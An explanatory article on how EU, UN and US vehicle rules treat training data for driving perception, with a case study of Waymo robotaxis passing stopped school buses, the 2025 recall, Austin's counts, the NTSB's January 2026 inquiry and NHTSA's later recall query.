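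Article 10 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts products that fall under certain existing EU laws from almost all of its requirements. These laws include the EU's regulations on general vehicle safety and on type approval, the procedure by which a national authority approves a type of car before it can be sold in the EU. A carmaker that trained its pedestrian detector on unrepresentative images would therefore not breach Article 10.

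Article 10 could still affect carmakers indirectly. The AI Act requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 10, into account when it writes certain further rules under the two vehicle regulations. This duty leaves the Commission a good deal of freedom, and a rule on driving data would bind carmakers only once it appeared in vehicle law.

Rules on the quality of driving data could go in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which the Commission adopted under the general vehicle safety regulation two years before the AI Act. It covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that carry passengers within a defined area and cars that park themselves. Makers must explain their safety concept, submit to an audit of their safety management, pass tests and report incidents after launch. If they rely on simulation, they must also document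 the data they used to check the simulator, including its quality and coverage. The regulation as adopted sets no limit on errors in the labels used to train or test a detector.

### Do UN rules require human-verified labels?

The new UN rules take a similar approach. In June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, adopted a regulation that covers automated driving systems in cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as number 185. The regulation is meant for countries that approve vehicles before sale. A parallel text, called a Global Technical Regulation, is open to countries with other systems, such as the United States.

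Both texts cover systems that perform "the full tactical and operational functions" of driving while active (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). They therefore do not cover driver assistance that needs constant supervision, such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised).

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists four main duties for manufacturers under the global text. They must run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation and on both tracks and real roads, document a safety case, and monitor the vehicles after launch. At a March meeting, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs.

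The annotation company Kognic describes the law differently. Its *Pre-Production Validation Challenges in Autonomy Systems*, last updated in October 2026, states that WP.29 regulations require "an auditable chain of human-verified ground truth" and that models without traceable datasets "cannot be legally certified". Kognic cites no clause for this, and it sells the service it describes as mandatory.

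The published summaries of the UN rules do not support Kognic's claim that people must verify labels, since none of the four duties requires it. The draft guidance on the rules, as GlobalAutoRegs describes it, explains the safety case and the credibility of simulations without creating new obligations, so it could not add this one. UN News reports that manufacturers need audited safety management systems, and Kognic may have stretched that into a rule about labels. An audit of those systems is much broader than a record of who checked each label.

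Carmakers may still need a record in practice of who labelled their test images and how many errors the labels contain. If a safety case relies on a detector's miss rate, the approval authority can reasonably ask for both. The need depends on how the carmaker argues its safety case, however. Another carmaker might use automatic labels and have people independently label a sample to measure the errors, or rely more on tests of the whole car.

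Kognic records who annotated each frame, which version of the guideline applied and how reviewers settled disagreements. These records would help a carmaker show traceability, one of the nine properties in ISO/PAS 8800. They would also have helped the interviewed team that could not find out which version of its rules had caused a problem.

### American carmakers certify themselves

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards and do not need government approval before selling them. NHTSA can later test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. The standards contain no requirements for training images or labels.

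The legal rules do regulate some of what a perception system must achieve. NHTSA's 2024 emergency-braking standard requires cars to brake for pedestrian dummies in daylight and in darkness. It tests the whole car, so a good detector score alone is not enough to pass. But a car that reacts only to people who look like the dummies can still pass, so the test would not reveal a problem such as SMIRK's with the road worker.

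According to Sidley, the UN's global text will apply to American makers only if the United States adopts it through its own rule-making. For now, American regulators mostly learn about driving data after something has gone wrong. For example, NHTSA did not ask Tesla how many images of fog and glare it had used to train and test its warning software until after nine crashes in poor visibility.

### How practitioners decide that they have tested enough

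Rules based on safety cases leave it to makers and auditors to decide when the evidence is sufficient. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews about how they do this with nine practitioners, including testers, engineers and managers, at nine companies in six countries. The interviews averaged about an hour. The researchers already knew seven of the nine or had met them through earlier industry projects. They did not inspect any test records, so the study shows how these people describe their work rather than what their companies do.

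None of them described a universal threshold. They combined written requirements, measures such as collisions and scenario coverage, comparisons with human drivers, and their own experience. Two said they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. Two others said time and resources influenced how much they tested.

Some companies look for saturation, moving towards release once the car has behaved as expected over a set number of kilometres. One practitioner described staged releases with a mileage target for each stage, and another found it hard to say how many kilometres were enough. Saturation is weak evidence that rare failures are absent. If a car has a dangerous failure once every 10 million kilometres on average, a team that drives 1 million kilometres has about a 90% chance of never seeing one.

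The practitioner who found mileage hard to judge also uses structured safety arguments and said that the top-level question, what counts as "safe enough", remains difficult. Participants knew of no generally effective way to settle acceptance criteria or to argue that learned systems are safe. They did have concrete methods for adding test scenarios, such as searching road data for new combinations, but no established way to tell when the collection was complete. It is similarly difficult to tell when an image dataset is complete.

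Kognic proposes a more direct release test than an average score. For each test scene, annotators mark the regions the system must get right, including areas it must report as empty, and the system passes or fails the scene. This prevents good results on roads and buildings from hiding a missed cyclist, but someone still has to choose the test scenes.

Another participant in Song and colleagues' study pointed out that a network can behave differently after engineers shrink and convert it to run on the car's computer. A miss rate measured on the development version may therefore not hold for the version in customers' cars. Engineers can check this by running the converted network on the same sealed test set, provided they have kept the set unchanged.

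## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

No company can test every situation before release, so it also has to find and correct faults in cars already on the road. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had to do this in late 2025, after its robotaxis began driving past school buses that had stopped for children. American school buses flash red lights and swing out a hinged stop sign, called a stop arm, while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and wait until the signals end. Waymo corrected its software, recalled the cars and recorded more school buses, but its cars still passed some stopped buses afterwards.

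### A new prediction method and an old rule

Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that companies fill in and NHTSA publishes. Waymo released a new version of its fifth-generation driving software on 20 August 2025 and rolled it out broadly in mid-September. On 22 September, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known result of the fault.

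A Waymo car in Atlanta passed a school bus on the same date. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm. The two accounts differ slightly, so they may describe different cars. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta event from a media report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October.

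Waymo traced the fault to the part of its software that predicts what other road users intend to do and the part that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. Earlier versions had the rule against blocking without showing this behaviour, but the August release changed the prediction method, and the combination caused the fault.

1. The car stops, or begins to stop, for a school bus with active signals.
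2. Using the new predictions, the software determines that the car may be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The rule against blocking takes precedence over waiting, and the car drives on.

The software could have labelled the bus, its lights and its stop arm correctly throughout. In that case, the car would still have driven on even if Waymo had trained its detector on ten times as many images of school buses, and a lower miss rate on a test set would not have revealed the fault. The new prediction method may have depended on data, as it could be a network trained on recorded traffic. The recall report does not specify whether Waymo changed the training data, the network or ordinary code.

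Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increased rate of its cars passing buses with extended stop arms. The reference to an increased rate suggests that some passes had happened before the August release, for other reasons. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer puts avoiding an obstruction ahead of waiting for a school bus.

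Waymo decided on a safety recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled vehicles and had already updated them. It attributed 12 citations dated between 25 September and 14 November to the fault, and reported no collisions.

### Austin's count

The school district in Austin, Texas, could check Waymo's correction independently because all 519 of its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. A contractor's staff review the footage, and district police then decide whether to send a citation.

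Waymo reported in a letter of 5 November that the update was in place. On 20 November, the district's lawyer wrote to Waymo that its cars had passed five more stopped school buses since that letter. In one case, according to the district's account quoted in Government Technology, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. These five passes are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have been running the old software.

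The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its software changes sufficient when it announced the recall.

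### Four hours with seven buses

In early December, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, offered Waymo his buses and a parking lot for further tests. Waymo brought two cars to the four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo could stage the scene it wanted, whereas Tesla's triggers capture a scene only when a car in the fleet encounters it.

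Waymo described the session as data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Flashing lights are hard to label because each lamp is dark part of the time, so a single frame may show no lit lamp even though the bus's signals are active. If the annotation guideline does not cover such frames, one annotator may mark the signals as active and another as off. Annotators need to see a short sequence of frames, and the network probably needs one as input too.

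At ten frames a second, one camera on each of the two cars would record 288,000 frames in four hours, but they would all show the same seven buses. If those buses were a random sample and a network read the signals correctly on all seven, it could still misread up to 35% of the district's other buses, at 95% confidence. The session was therefore more useful for adding variety to the training data than for measuring an error rate. Published accounts also don't mention children or passing traffic, which can hide the signals on a real street.

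Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in Austin again on 11, 13 and 19 December, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Every affected car had been running the corrected software for more than three weeks by then, so these cases are much better evidence of a remaining problem than the five in November. They don't show that the recordings were useless, because Waymo was still reviewing the recordings in January and they may not yet have affected the software in its cars.

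By mid-January the district had counted 24 passes since the start of the school year. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the recalled fault, so at least half of the district's cases seem to need another explanation. Hafezizadeh also said some cars did not stop at all, whereas the recall concerned cars that stopped or slowed and then drove on.

### The remote worker's answer

The best-documented case of a Waymo robotaxi passing a stopped school bus occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened an inquiry on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). In March the NTSB published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

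At about 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a bus stopped to pick up students on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. A Waymo car with nobody inside came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote-assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, who advises driverless cars from a distance. Another vehicle passed the bus before the worker replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, as did the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

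This failure differs from the one in the recall. The software stopped the car correctly, but it had evidently not determined whether the bus's signals were active, even in daylight and clear weather. More images of bus signals, with accurate labels, might have made it unnecessary to query the worker. Once the software sent the query, the car's next move depended on the worker's answer.

Like an annotator, the worker put the scene into one of two classes, but did so live, and the software treated the answer as correct. Annotation companies often have several people label the same image, but on 12 January only one person answered. Even the district's camera footage, which only leads to a fine, goes through two rounds of review.

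A wrong label given live can send a car past children seconds later, whereas a single labeling error in a large training set usually does little harm.

Suppose a worker wrongly answers "No" for one in 500 buses with active signals. If the car drove on only after two workers had separately answered "No", and their mistakes were independent, it would pass one such bus in 250,000. The real gain would be smaller, since two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake. Asking twice takes longer, but waiting beside a bus with no active signals does little harm beyond the delay.

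Alternatively, Waymo could program the car to stay put whenever its own network detects an extended stop arm, whatever the worker replies. A false detection could then leave the car stuck in traffic, the kind of situation remote assistance is meant to resolve.

The wording of the question may also have mattered, since "active signals" could mean only the lights or also include the stop arms. Both were active on 12 January, so the ambiguity alone does not explain the answer. The NTSB's preliminary account does not describe the images the worker saw or the instructions they had.

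If Waymo stores such answers as training labels, the "No" would train its network to treat a bus with flashing lights and extended arms as inactive. Waymo could catch such errors by checking each answer against later frames. If the stop arm folds in after the worker answers, it must have been out at the time of the answer.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the 2025 correction was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, according to the Reuters report *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026). A recall query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's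 blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing.

The statement that most incidents came after the correction is little evidence of whether it helped without the total and the dates. Suppose Waymo cars passed 10 buses in the two months before the correction and 12 in the year after it. More than half of the passes would have come after the correction, even though the monthly rate fell from five to one.

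Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Both this and NHTSA's statement can be true if the later incidents happened between mid-November and March or did not lead to citations. Citations are an incomplete measure because a pass leads to one only if somebody records it and the police act on it. The first known event of September 2025, for example, did not lead to one. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

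### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That figure does not count improper passes of school buses unless they lead to such a crash, and Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled fault. Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers improperly pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not give the rates.

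Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses, 24 of them to Waymo. Assistant Chief Travis Pickford acknowledged that this was a small part of the total, but said that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage, because the company is responsible for a whole fleet, which meets far more buses than most people do in one car. There is still reason to treat the fleet as a single driver, because its cars run much the same software and a fault in one is likely to recur in the others until Waymo corrects it.

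A fair comparison needs the number of times each group encountered a stopped bus. The pass counts in this table are rounded from Austin's figures, and the encounter counts are invented.

| Drivers | Encounters with a stopped bus | Passes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1,000,000 | 7,000 | 0.7% |
| Waymo, if its cars met few buses | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% |
| Waymo, if its cars met many buses | 10,000 | 24 | 0.24% |

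The 24 passes could make Waymo more than three times worse than human drivers or almost three times better, depending on how often its vehicles encountered stopped school buses. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December 2025. The recall report that Waymo filed a week later lists citations but does not include the number of encounters.

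Comparing favourably with other drivers would still be a low standard. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's car did no worse than most of the traffic around it. The new UN rules for driverless systems use as their benchmark a competent human driver, who would stop for a school bus.

### What better data could have done

Waymo could have caught the fault behind its recall before release with a regression test, which checks that a new software version still handles the situations the old one handled correctly. Engineers would collect recordings of stopped school buses, label when the signals start and end, and replay each recording in simulation with the new version. The version fails if the car moves before the signals end. Replay is often misleading because the recorded traffic cannot react to the simulated car, but this is less of a problem here because a bus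 stays still while loading children.

If the August release drove on too early in 2% of bus encounters, a test set of 20 independent recordings would have had a 33% chance of showing the fault at least once, and a set of 150 would have had a 95% chance. The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the November correction, but not how many bus encounters the validation covered. It does not show whether Waymo ran such a test on the August release.

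A measured rate per encounter would also have made the fault easier to spot after release. Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, so the 12 citations over seven weeks amount to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. If a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, that is one citation per 240 encounters, and passes that drew no citation would raise the rate further. Waymo did notice the increased rate, but it took 38 days from the first known event to decide to send out a correction. A count of passes per encounter, updated daily, might have shortened that delay.

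Images of light patterns, sorted by type of bus, address a different weakness, the uncertainty about signals that led to the question on 12 January. The dataset requirement should also cover the direction of approach, because the stop arms are on the driver's side. A car coming from the bus's right, as in Atlanta, may have no view of them and has to rely on the lights. Seven types of bus, four directions and two lighting conditions (day and dusk) give 56 combinations. To support a claim that the miss rate is at most 1% in each combination, Waymo would need about 300 independent encounters per combination without a miss, or 16,800 in total. Staged sessions can fill gaps in the training data, but repeated passes by the same parked bus are not independent encounters.

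Engineers have to choose, when they design the system, whether staying stopped for a school bus should take precedence over keeping out of its way. They could not have settled this by collecting more data. Better detection would not have corrected the worker's answer, though it might have made the question rarer. Waymo has since had trouble with another kind of instruction to stop. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a recall of all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals. No public evidence links that fault to the school bus cases.

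The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the 12 January event or of the similar ones in Austin, and it intends to issue safety recommendations. NHTSA has not yet determined why Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after the correction. The later passes could have come from misread signals, wrong answers by remote workers, a remaining conflict between driving rules, or some mixture. Each cause would need a different remedy. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for video of any remote assistance in each incident and for Waymo's method of detecting and classifying stopped buses. Similar records for the later passes could show how many began with a perception error and how many with a remote worker's answer.
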